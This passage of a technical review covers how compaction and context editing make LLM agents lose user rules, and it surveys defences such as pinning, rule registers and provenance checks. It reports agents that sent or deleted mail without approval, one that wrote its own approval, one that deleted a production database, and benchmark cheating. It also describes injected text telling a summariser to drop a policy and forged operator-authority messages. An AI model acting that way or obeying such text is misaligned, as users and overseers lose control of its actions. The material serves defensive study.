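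| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The study's headline figure of 17% is the average of its 24 results, few of which are close to it. The open-weight summarisers average 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%. Even with the same model and prompt, the result can be 98% in research and 7% in chat.

The chat histories were probably the hardest because Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summariser had to recognise one sentence among about 257 user messages as a rule for everything that followed. Real users seldom change topic that often within one chat.

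Compliance is harder to interpret, since a model that has never seen the constraint will still pick the compliant answer about half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate an effective retention:

effective retention = (*c* − *b*) / (*u* − *b*)

Here *c* is the compliance rate after compaction, *b* is the rate with the full history but no constraint, and *u* is the rate when the constraint comes right after the summary. A score of 1 means compliance after compaction was as high as *u*, and 0 means it was no higher than with no constraint at all. For gpt-oss with Pi's prompt in the tool-use setting, *c* was 60.7%, *b* was 46.1% and *u* was 98.4%, which gives a score of 14.6/52.3, or about 0.28.

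Compliance was also low without compaction, because the constraint was 100,000 tokens back. With the full history and the constraint in its original place at the top, the model complied only 59% to 71% of the time.

The pattern held when the model could act freely. In a version with six of the constraints and real tool definitions, the model complied 28% of the time without the constraint, 73% with it in the full history and 32% after compaction. When the constraint came after the summary, compliance was 99.7%. In one case, the user had told the model to draft messages but never send them. After compaction, the user asked it to e-mail Sarah, and it called `send_email`.

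### Position, length and wording

A constraint is more likely to survive when it comes late in the history, although the natural place to state a rule is at the start. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss with Pi's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last one before compaction. Wang and colleagues think this is because the instruction to summarise comes at the end of the history, close to the late constraints. When they halved the history to 50,000 tokens, the figures rose to 59%, 70% and 81%. The early constraints gained most, which fits this explanation because the shorter history put them much closer to the instruction.

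Summaries of shorter histories generally lose fewer constraints. At 10,000 tokens, retention in the tool-use setting reached about 90%. Part of the reason may be that summaries hardly grow with the history. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss wrote an average of 533 tokens about a tool-use history of 10,000 tokens, a reduction of about 19-fold, and 631 about one of 100,000, a reduction of about 160-fold. Compacting earlier would make each summary less likely to lose a constraint, but the agent would have to summarise more often.

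Emphasising or repeating a constraint makes summaries more likely to retain it, up to a point. With the same summariser and setting, retention was 24% for a plainly worded constraint at the top of the history. It rose to 38% when the user called the constraint important and to 36% when the user said that it applied for the rest of the session. Doing both gave 37%, so combining the phrases added nothing. In the chat setting, repeating a constraint in up to about ten messages raised retention quickly, but the gains had stopped by around 30.

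Developers can also change the summarisation prompt. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every user constraint that should govern later responses. In the chat setting, retention rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3, so most constraints were still lost.

### Company rules and the choice of summariser

Chen tested what agents do when a request conflicts with a lost rule. In each of nine scenarios, the agent receives a policy, such as a ban on e-mailing anyone outside the company. It then does a series of harmless tasks before getting a request it can fulfil only by breaking the policy. Software checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement. Chen ran each scenario three times per condition with each of seven models.

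No model broke the policy while it was fully visible. After one compaction, the models took the forbidden action in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they were given no policy. On average, one compaction therefore removed nearly two thirds of the policy's effect.

Violation rates after compaction varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 had no violations, compared with 44% without a policy, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 4%, compared with 63%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the policy more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never received one (37%). Chen suggests that the summary left out the rule while making the pending task look normal. But the difference is between 16 and 10 episodes out of 27, and could be chance.

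Five of the policies were soft rules, which forbid something normally harmless, such as a purchase above $100 or an e-mail in a language other than English. The other four were hard safety norms against actions such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for soft rules and by 6 for hard ones. Training makes models reluctant to do what the hard norms forbid, so they often refuse even when the policy is gone, but compliance with a soft rule depends entirely on its text being in the context. The mail user's rule is soft because deleting old newsletters on request is a normal task for a mail assistant.

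Chen also separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke a soft rule, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
| - | - | - | - |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent. The evidence that the summariser matters is strong, since the average violation rate ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. GLM's good record as an agent came from its own summaries, and when given one from DeepSeek it broke the rule in 53% of episodes. But the acting model matters too. Averaged over the three summarisers, the rate ranges from 29% for Claude to 55% for DeepSeek. A developer who hands summarisation to a cheaper model may therefore change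 how well the agent keeps to its rules, even though the agent's own model stays the same.

When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the policy was a user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. It had no effect when the policy was in the system message, which the harness did not compact.

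An attacker can exploit the summariser too. Chen planted text in the material the agent read, telling the summariser to omit the "deprecated compliance preamble". Across all seven models, this did no better than ordinary compaction, with violations in 28% of episodes, but on GLM violations rose from 0% to 22%. In a later test on soft rules, Chen tried several wordings on three models. The original wording did not work on Claude, but a note that cited the token budget as the reason led to violations in 65% of episodes, compared with 40% for the same bulky document without the note. Anyone who can send the mail assistant's user a long e-mail could attempt this.

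### Losses over repeated compactions

A long run produces many summaries, each written from the one before. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Salle and colleagues studied this process in much longer runs on ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds an existing program. The benchmark's first message gives three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation.

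Claude Sonnet 5 checked every summary for the three rules. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. A human labelled 110 summaries and mostly agreed with Sonnet. Where they differed, Sonnet had usually counted a rule as present and the human had not, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

The early loss is large, but the later losses are smaller than one might expect. Suppose each compaction drops each surviving rule with the same probability *p*, independently of what happened before. The first summary gives *p* = 0.92/3, or about 0.31. After *k* compactions, the expected number of missing rules is

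3 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)

For *k* = 10 this comes to about 2.9, well above the observed 1.93.

Differences between models explain at least part of the gap. Of the three rules, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. Opus never lost all three. Averaging over such different models makes the loss rise more slowly than the formula predicts, because the easily lost rules disappear early and most of the rest are in runs that keep them. In the extreme case, where some runs lost their rules at once and the others never lost any, the average would stay at 0.92. A rule that survives the first summary may also be safer later, because it is now in a short text, perhaps under a heading for instructions, instead of far back in a long history.

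Few runs go past 28 compactions, so the figure for the thirtieth summary is less certain. Many runs reach a tenth summary, but most of these summaries come from the two GPT models, because Opus compacted only about 5 times per run even with the lowest trigger. The GPT models lose more rules, which raises the average. With an equal mix of models, the figure for the tenth summary would probably be even further below 2.9.

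### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code, taken from the SWE-chat collection. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. One judge found that the next summary preserved 81% of them, and a second judge, from another company, found about 75%. Both figures are far above the 17% in ConPACT, but the two studies measured different things.

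To begin with, the two studies define constraints differently. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints are feature requirements, which specify what the agent should build. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, many of these would be part of the goal. The summaries lost only 6% of the feature requirements, but 36% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 37% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X". The last two groups are the closest to standing constraints, and the mail user's rule resembles both.

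The constraints also differ in how they relate to the work. A summary of a half-built program will naturally mention the features the program needs. ConPACT instead adds rules such as "write every number as a word" to unrelated histories, so a summary can describe the task fully without mentioning the rule. ConPACT's judge was also stricter, requiring the summary to state the constraint as an instruction, whereas a SWE-chat summary passed if it clearly implied the constraint.

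Placement and summary length probably account for some of the rest. ConPACT normally puts the constraint in the first message, the worst position, while users in SWE-chat could state theirs at any point before the compaction. ConPACT's summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories. If Claude Code's summaries were longer, they had more room for rules, and Chen's results suggest that the extra room matters.

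Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written into real GitHub issues, using the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues. The constraints were again in the first message. Although these rules were part of the task, none of the methods tested (truncation, token deletion and open-weight summarisers) kept more than 29% of them. Being part of the task is therefore not enough to preserve a rule when the summariser is weak and the rule is far back in the history.

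Both percentages can be correct for what they measure, but neither is a good estimate for an arbitrary agent. For the mail assistant with a strong summariser, the nearest guide is probably the 64% for process rules and exclusions, which would mean losing the rule in about one in three compactions.

### Whether keeping the rule is enough

Chen's results suggest that whether agents follow a policy depends on whether it survives compaction. Across five models, agents broke the policy in none of the 90 episodes in which it survived, and in 38% of the 315 in which it did not. When GLM received a summary without the policy, it broke the policy 60% of the time, but the rate fell to zero when Chen edited the same summary to put the policy back. This is strong evidence that the missing text caused the violations.

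A lost rule does harm less often in ordinary work than in Chen's scenarios, which always end with a request that conflicts with the rule. A coding agent may never have a reason to break the rule it has lost. After a compaction in ProgramBench, agents broke 23 of 3,940 rules that the summary had dropped (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 that it had kept (0.3%). In SWE-chat, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both datasets, but Salle and colleagues caution that either difference could be due to chance. Compaction can't explain most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, since 10 of its 12 offending runs broke a rule before their first compaction.

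Checking a summary for stated rules can also miss other losses. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of a coding agent, argues that after compaction an agent must also work out what it had intended to do and which of its claims it had established. The study used a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, because weaker models leave more gaps in their summaries and are less able to reason around them.

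The inbox experiment shows that an agent can break a rule that is still in its context. In the 13 sessions where the agent deleted mail after the reminder, the rule was in the first message after the summary. In one of them, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted a message. In another, it asked the user for confirmation but called `delete_email` in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight messages. The user had approved none of these deletions.

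The summary may have made the reminder less effective. Where it had changed "suggest deletions" to "delete", the agent's task description conflicted with its rule to wait. The experiment also used a different model from Chen's.

The number of decisions probably matters as well. Chen's agents made one decision each, while the mail agent could take hundreds of steps. If an agent with the rule in its context had a 0.3% chance of breaking it at each step, 90 single decisions would have about a three-in-four chance of producing no violations, which is what Chen found. Over a session of 50 steps, the same agent would have about a 14% chance of breaking the rule at least once, close to the 13 in 100 sessions in which Wang and colleagues observed a violation.

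## Keeping constraints outside the summary

The harness can prevent summarisation from permanently removing the mail user's rule by storing the rule elsewhere and showing it to the model again after each compaction. It can put the rule in a protected system message, pin it, or have a second model extract rules from the user's messages into a register. Developers can also keep the oldest messages word for word or ask the summariser to preserve rules, but these simpler methods offer less protection. All these methods are advisory because they change only what the model reads.

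### System messages, oldest turns and summary prompts

Some harnesses never compact the system message, so a rule placed there survives any number of summaries. When Chen put the policy there, compaction caused no extra violations. However, the developer writes the system message, so a rule that the mail user types into the chat stays in the ordinary history unless the developer's code copies it into the system message.

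*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replayed recorded agent histories through two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, at different levels of pressure, defined as the tokens of ordinary material divided by the tokens available for it. A policy in a protected message survived at every level, up to 3. When the same policy was an early message in the history, AutoGen's token-limited method kept it in 15% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in none from 0.75 upwards. The original recordings never exceeded a pressure of 0.12, so the replay does not show how often such losses happen in practice.

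In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the policy was missing or damaged in 20 of 90 runs, but no run produced an unsafe action. The tool descriptions still contained hints of the policy, which may explain the result.

Keeping the oldest turn along with the newest ones also prevented every violation in Chen's tests, whereas keeping only the newest turns led to violations in 38% of episodes. But Chen's scenarios always begin with the policy. The oldest turns would not contain a rule that the mail user adds in the fortieth message. Even an early rule can disappear under pressure. An AutoGen method that keeps both ends of the history retained Santos-Grueiro's policy in 43% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in none at a pressure of 3.

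The easiest change is to ask the summariser to preserve every user constraint, but retention stayed below 40% in the long chats that Wang and colleagues tested. Compliance rose from 55% to 66% with gpt-oss's summaries and from 56% to 71% with Qwen3's, compared with about 50% when the constraint is absent.

### Pinning

Pinning stores a rule apart from the history and puts it back after every compaction. Chen's version works as follows.

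1. The harness copies the rule into a buffer outside the message history.
2. When the history reaches the trigger, the summariser shortens the history but cannot change the buffer.
3. The harness inserts the exact text of the rule into the new, shorter context.
4. At each step, the harness checks that the context still contains the rule's full meaning.

After compaction, the mail assistant would receive the summary, the recent messages and the sentence "Do not delete or send anything until I confirm", even if the summary omitted it.

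The seven models Chen tested broke a policy in 30% of episodes after ordinary compaction, but in none with pinning. A larger run with five models also had no violations with pinning, which puts the true rate in these scenarios below about 1.4%. The pinned policy took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

A rule could also prevent violations by making the agent refuse permitted actions, so Chen tested seven of these, such as e-mailing a colleague inside the company. Agents completed them 99% of the time with pinning and 90% of the time when the policy was in its usual place in the full history. Chen suggests the explicit reminder helped the agents distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

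Pinning a rule guarantees that it stays in the context, but not that the model will follow it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models on a standing rule over 12 turns of conversation. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could state the rule when asked but had not followed it. Zhu and Yuan then repeated the rule at every turn, checked each response and allowed up to two retries. This raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model, from 54% to 78% at the twelfth turn.

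Pinned rules also take up space, and a long list may not fit. Without a check before the model call, pinning can then lose rules as silently as a summary does. In 25 of 48 overload tests, Santos-Grueiro's pinning method called the model with some active rules missing. With a check added, the harness stopped in those 25 cases instead.

### Extracting rules from the user's messages

A rule has to be identified before a harness can pin it. Chen's scenarios each contain one explicit policy, but a real user may mention a rule halfway through a message about something else. Wang and colleagues use a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find such rules.

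1. After each user message, the harness sends the small model that message, the assistant's previous reply and the register of rules found so far.
2. The model looks for instructions meant to last. Its prompt tells it to consider whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later, and to leave out anything uncertain.
3. For each new rule, the model returns a one-sentence version and the user's words that support it. It uses the assistant's reply only to work out references such as "do that going forward", and the register only to avoid duplicates.
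4. The harness adds the new rules to the register.
5. At compaction, the harness appends the whole register to the summary.

The table gives results averaged over the compactors that Wang and colleagues tested. The last column shows compliance when they placed the correct rule directly after the summary.

| Setting | Rules kept by summary | Rules in register | Compliance, summary only | Compliance with register | Compliance with correct rule |
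| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

With the register, compliance was almost as high as with the correct rule. The extra work took 0.03 seconds for a 100,000-token history with one user message, and at most about 13 seconds for chats with an average of 257 user messages. The extractor was least reliable on rules about what the system may do, such as the mail user's, catching 88% of them on average and 83% in chats. The retention figures do not count ordinary requests that the extractor mistakenly registers as rules, which could restrict the agent needlessly.

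The test for lasting instructions may exclude the mail user's rule. If the user says "don't delete anything until I confirm" while asking for one clean-up, the extractor could treat the rule as part of that task and leave it out, even though a single clean-up can last through several compactions. A developer could instead have the extractor keep any instruction that applies beyond the next step.

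### A rule the user withdraws

Suppose the mail user later writes, "You don't need to ask about newsletters any more." The extractor that Wang and colleagues describe only adds rules, so the old rule would stay in the register and return after every compaction.

Zhu and Yuan tested this problem with seven models in five scenarios. When the models had only the conversation, they followed the withdrawn or outdated rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the harness also inserted an outdated register, they followed it in 26. With an updated register, they never did. An outdated register can be worse than none. For the mail assistant, an outdated entry might cause only an unnecessary question, but if the user had first allowed deletions and later required confirmation, it could lead to lost mail.

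Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, treats each instruction as a record with a source, a scope, a condition and a status. Applied to the mail assistant, the scheme would work like this:

| The user writes | What happens to the rule |
| - | - |
| "Ask me before deleting anything" | It becomes active |
| "Just this once, delete these without asking" | An exception suspends it, and then it becomes active again |
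| "Ask only before deleting mail from people I know" | The new rule replaces it |
| "You don't need to ask any more" | It ends permanently |
| "While I'm on holiday, don't send anything" | A new rule stays dormant until the holiday starts |

If the harness recorded "just this once" as a withdrawal, the assistant would stop asking altogether. A plain "yes, delete those 212" should not change the rule's status, because it meets the condition only for those messages.

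Erasing a withdrawn rule from the register may not be enough, since the original instruction can survive in the summary or the recent messages. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether models kept obeying a coding rule after the user had withdrawn it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, kept obeying a withdrawn rule in 1% of cases when the conversation contained two such rules and in 40% when it contained eight. Stronger models did not have this problem. Zhu's register marks a withdrawn rule with a "tombstone", a record that the rule existed and no longer applies, and compiles the remaining rules into a single list. This reduced the error rate by 19 percentage points compared with retrying faulty answers on the same budget. A one-sentence note that the rule no longer applied had about a third of that effect.

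### Rules about one folder, conflicting rules and implied rules

While discussing a folder called Taxes, the user might say, "Don't delete anything in this folder." If the harness pins those exact words, "this folder" may seem to mean a different folder, such as Receipts, when the assistant rereads them later. Santos-Grueiro calls this misbinding, where a rule stays visible but is applied to the wrong object. The proposed remedy is to store a stable identifier, such as the folder's internal ID, instead of a pronoun. Wang and colleagues' extractor can rewrite the sentence with the folder's name, but only if the name appears in the current message, the assistant's previous reply or the register. Misbinding had the weakest support in Santos-Grueiro's experiments, so it is more a logical possibility than a measured problem.

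Pinning does not determine which of two conflicting rules takes priority. The mail user might say "send nothing until I confirm" and later "always reply to my daughter's school straight away". Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, gives a more serious example, in which one policy stops an agent from sending e-mail and another requires it to alert an emergency contact if someone is at risk of self-harm. Most of the systems Baracaldo reviewed choose a policy by how closely its text resembles the request, which does not establish which policy matters more. Traditional access control sets the priority in advance, as when a hospital system lets an emergency doctor open a chart that is normally off limits. A mail assistant could ask the user which rule has priority when the user adds the second one, before the school writes.

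A user can also imply a rule without stating it. Someone who refuses three times to delete receipts probably wants to keep them, but the harness has no sentence to pin. Chen's method excludes such cases, and Wang and colleagues' extractor must leave out anything uncertain. A good summary might do better because it can include the three refusals, from which the model can infer the rule. A register therefore works best as a supplement to the summary.

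### Who may change a stored rule

An editable register needs a check on who is allowed to change it. The mail user may withdraw their own rule, but the sender of an e-mail may not. The assistant may not either, because it could otherwise write its own approval, as one agent did in the inbox experiment.

Chen tested whether models could recognise a genuine policy change from its text. When recent text falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel a pinned policy, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the policy as something conversation could not override reduced them only to 10%. Real and forged updates both reach the model as text in the same context, and a forger can copy any wording a real operator would use. A stronger label adds more text but does not show which update is real. Chen concludes that changes need a trusted channel outside the text the model reads.

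Santos-Grueiro therefore bases authority on provenance, meaning where the harness received a message. A command typed into the user's authenticated session can change the user's rules, while the same words in an e-mail remain data. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for checking tool calls, restricts facts in a similar way. Its code accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's own turns, so an agent cannot establish that "the user has approved" by writing it. Untrusted material can also influence what a summary omits, so the summariser should not be able to change the register.

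Provenance is not enough when the user pastes a stranger's e-mail into the chat, because the stranger's instructions then arrive through the user's channel. An extractor could mistake them for the user's own, so the interface should show the user any change to the register and make it easy to undo.

### Moving the rule into code

Even a perfectly maintained register is only advisory. Baracaldo calls relying on such text "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites an agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo argues that code should enforce any rule precise enough for code to check, though the text can still help the model plan.

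*NOMOS* shows what such a rule might look like. Each compiled rule lists the tools it covers, specifies whether it forbids them or sets a precondition, includes a condition that code can test, and keeps the original sentence for later review. The mail user's rule would require the user's confirmation before `delete_mail` or `send_mail` runs, and the harness could check for that confirmation before every call.

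The main objection is that many instructions depend too much on context to be written as code. "Don't delete anything I might need" gives no folder, sender or date that a program could test. Baracaldo accepts that for some policies, such as a ban on excessive flattery, the only option is enforcement by a model, without guarantees. Even "until I confirm" can be ambiguous. If the user replies "looks good" to a list of 212 newsletters, the code needs a rule for whether that approval also covers nine more found by a later search.

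Using a model to translate instructions into code can introduce errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the translator may omit a clause or misstate a condition, and the code will then enforce the wrong rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states that there is no direct way to check that a translation is correct, because the original sentence may have more than one meaning.

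These objections limit what code can cover, but they are not a reason to leave precise rules in a prompt. Some systems already separate rules that code can enforce from those it can't. The compiler in *VIGIL* (2026) marks a rule "Unsupported" if it cannot connect the rule to known actions and conditions. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car assistants that turns a rule back into advisory text if it cannot validate the action the rule requires. The mail assistant could likewise enforce confirmation in code and pin "don't delete anything I might need" as text. It should tell the user which rules it enforces in code, because someone who thinks both are guaranteed may leave the assistant unattended.

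## Context editing: deleting old tool results and reasoning

Unlike summarisation, context editing usually leaves the user's messages unchanged, including the mail user's rule about confirmation. It removes other items by rule, most often the oldest tool results, and normally leaves a placeholder in each gap.

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, define one version exactly, under the name observation masking. Each turn *i* consists of the model's reasoning *r*ᵢ, its action *a*ᵢ and the tool's result *o*ᵢ. At turn *t*, with a window of *M* turns, the model receives each earlier turn as

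- (*r*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, placeholder) if *i* < *t* − *M*
- (*r*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) if *i* ≥ *t* − *M*

The system prompt and the user's task always stay in the context. In an early test with a coding agent, tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so masking them frees most of the space. But the reasoning and actions still accumulate, so a long enough run will need a summary too.

### Clearing tool results

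LangChain modelled its context-editing layer on a feature of Anthropic's API, and the two have nearly the same defaults. The table draws on Anthropic's *Context editing* and LangChain's *ClearToolUsesEdit*.

| Option | What it controls | Anthropic | LangChain |
| - | - | - | - |
| `trigger` | The context size at which clearing starts | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| `keep` | How many recent tool results stay | 3 | 3 |
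| `clear_at_least` | The minimum number of tokens to remove | None | 0 |
| `exclude_tools` | Tools whose results always stay | None | None |
| `clear_tool_inputs` | Whether the arguments of old calls go too | No | No |
| Placeholder | The text left in the gap | Anthropic's wording | "[cleared]", or the developer's wording |

Suppose the mail assistant has opened 50 doubtful messages of about 1,900 tokens each, and the rest of its context is 6,000 tokens. The total of 101,000 is over the trigger. Under Anthropic's defaults, the API replaces the first 47 results with placeholders and keeps the last three, which leaves about 12,000 tokens. The context still contains all 50 `read_mail` calls with their message IDs, and the exact wording of the user's instruction to wait for confirmation.

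The middleware can also fail to clear anything. codeonym's LangChain forum post *`ContextEditingMiddleware` / `ClearToolUsesEdit` not clearing tool messages despite exceeding token threshold* describes a conversation that reached about 31,200 tokens without any tool results being cleared, although the trigger was 20,000. The cause was a conflict with another middleware layer, and the problem was fixed by a replacement that matched results to calls differently. Anthropic's API makes such a fault easier to notice because each response includes the number of tool results and tokens the API cleared.

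### Clearing the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Anthropic returns this reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the harness sends back with later requests. A second Anthropic strategy clears older blocks and, unless the developer changes its settings, keeps the thinking from only one turn. If the developer does not request this strategy, recent models keep all their thinking and older models keep only the last turn's, according to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context editing*.

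A turn here runs from one user message to the next, however many tools the model calls in between, so the mail assistant keeps its reasoning about every message while it sorts the inbox. When the user replies "yes, delete them", a new turn starts and the default setting clears all of that reasoning. The assistant then deletes the messages without access to its reasons for choosing them, unless it also wrote those reasons in a reply.

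Claude Code had a more severe form of this in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a change on 26 March was meant to clear old thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared thinking on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current work disappeared. Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why", and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

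This incident shows that an agent can keep running after it loses its earlier reasoning, which makes the loss hard to spot. It doesn't show that clearing reasoning is always harmful. When Salle and colleagues removed older reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score fell on one benchmark, but two other models' scores did not.

In newer Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each thinking block is valid only with the exact instructions, tools and messages that came before it. If the developer's own code changes an earlier message, the API may reject the request or drop the later thinking. Anthropic's server-side clearing never has this effect. LangChain's middleware edits messages before they reach the API, so with these models the agent could lose its reasoning as well as its old tool results.

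### Why fewer tokens may not cost less

Providers charge less for the start of a prompt if it matches the start of one they recently processed. Deleting an old result changes the prompt from that point on, so the provider has to process everything after it again.

*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a fresh token costs ten times as much as a cached one. Suppose a context of *N* tokens is fully cached and the harness removes *C* tokens near its start. With the price of one fresh token as the unit, the next call costs *N* − *C* instead of 0.1*N*, which is 0.9*N* − *C* more. Each later call then saves 0.1*C*. If the mail assistant clears 89,000 of its 101,000 tokens, it recovers the extra cost on the following call. If it clears only 5,000, it needs about 170 more calls. This is why Anthropic's API has a `clear_at_least` option, which sets a minimum number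 of tokens to remove and skips the edit if that minimum cannot be met.

Satish and colleagues observed the same effect in practice. With one model, clearing old results only when the context passed a threshold cut the bill by 29%, while clearing after every step cut it by only 5%.

### Effects on task performance

When Anthropic released context editing in September 2025, it reported in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* that context editing alone improved performance by 29% on an internal set of complex search tasks. Adding a memory tool, which lets the model save notes in files, raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web-search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context.

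Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the baseline score, or specify whether 29% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. The baseline used no context management. If some baseline runs stopped because the context was full, part of the gain came from letting them continue, which summarisation might have done equally well.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summarisation by running a coding agent on 500 real software issues. Masking kept the last ten tool results. The summariser condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten turns.

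| Model | Solved: full history | Solved: masking | Solved: summary | Cost per task: full history | Cost: masking | Cost: summary |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
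| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking and summarisation were within one percentage point of each other in four of the five rows, well inside the margin of error of about four points. In the fifth, both did worse than keeping the full history, and summarisation did worst. Masking was the cheapest method in four rows.

Part of the cost difference came from longer runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. However, Qwen3-32B had longer runs with masking.

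The window also needs tuning for each harness. A window of ten turns worked well in SWE-agent, but performance in OpenHands fell sharply until the researchers widened it to 58 turns. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, so ten turns contain less useful material.

Those models are now old, but the larger study by Satish and colleagues, with nearly 35,000 runs of three small open-weight models, had broadly similar results. The table gives the share of software issues solved.

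| Model | Full history | Clearing at a threshold | Clearing after every step | Summary of the whole history |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.0% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 42.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 55.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% | 52.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 41.0% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 28.3% |

The last column makes summaries look worse than they are, because these summaries replaced everything, including the recent results that clearing kept. When the summary covered only the older part of the context, Devstral solved 55.3% and GLM 41.3%, slightly more than with clearing at a threshold. The harness also started clearing at 13,000 to 21,000 tokens, far below the usual default.

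On a second benchmark of command-line tasks, 11 of 12 methods lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that these tasks depend more on results that exist only in the history, not in files.

### A message about a legal hold

After clearing, the mail assistant can reread any message that is still on the server, but it needs some indication that there is something worth rereading. Suppose one of the 50 messages came from the company's lawyer and explained that a contract with a supplier, Northgate, was under legal hold. The company must then keep all records of the contract because of a possible lawsuit.

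1. The assistant opens the lawyer's message, the ninth of the 50. It decides that this is not a newsletter and opens the next one without comment.
2. After the fiftieth message, the harness replaces the first 47 results with placeholders.
3. The user asks the assistant to find old supplier mail that could go too.
4. A search returns 30 messages, six of them about the Northgate contract. Nothing in the context now connects Northgate with a legal hold.
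5. The assistant proposes deleting all 30.

The assistant obeyed its user by asking first, but its proposal was wrong. It could have reread the ninth message, since the call and the message ID were still in the context, but the placeholder for that message looked the same as the other 46.

Pinning would not have helped, because the harness pins the user's rules and this fact arrived in a tool result. Excluding `read_mail` from clearing would have preserved the message, but also nearly all the text that clearing was meant to remove. A remark by the assistant, such as "Northgate is under legal hold", would have survived, because clearing leaves the model's replies in place. If the developer also enables Anthropic's memory tool, Claude receives a warning before clearing starts and can save important facts to a file. Both the remark and the file depend on the model recognising, while it is looking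 for newsletters, that the hold matters. A hold on the mail server itself would be more reliable, because it would block the deletion whatever the assistant remembered.

Other losses are harder to repair, even for an agent that knows what is missing.

| Cleared item | What the agent can still do |
| - | - |
| A message still on the server | Read it again and get the same text |
| A list of search results | Search again, but the list may have changed |
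| A delivery status or a live web page | Check the current state, but not the state on which it based an earlier decision |
| A password or code shown only once | Nothing, unless the harness saved a copy |
| Confirmation that an e-mail went out | Look in the sent folder; calling `send_mail` again would send a second copy |
| An error from a failed attempt | Try again, possibly repeating the same mistake |
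| The model's own reasoning | Write new reasoning, which may differ from the old |

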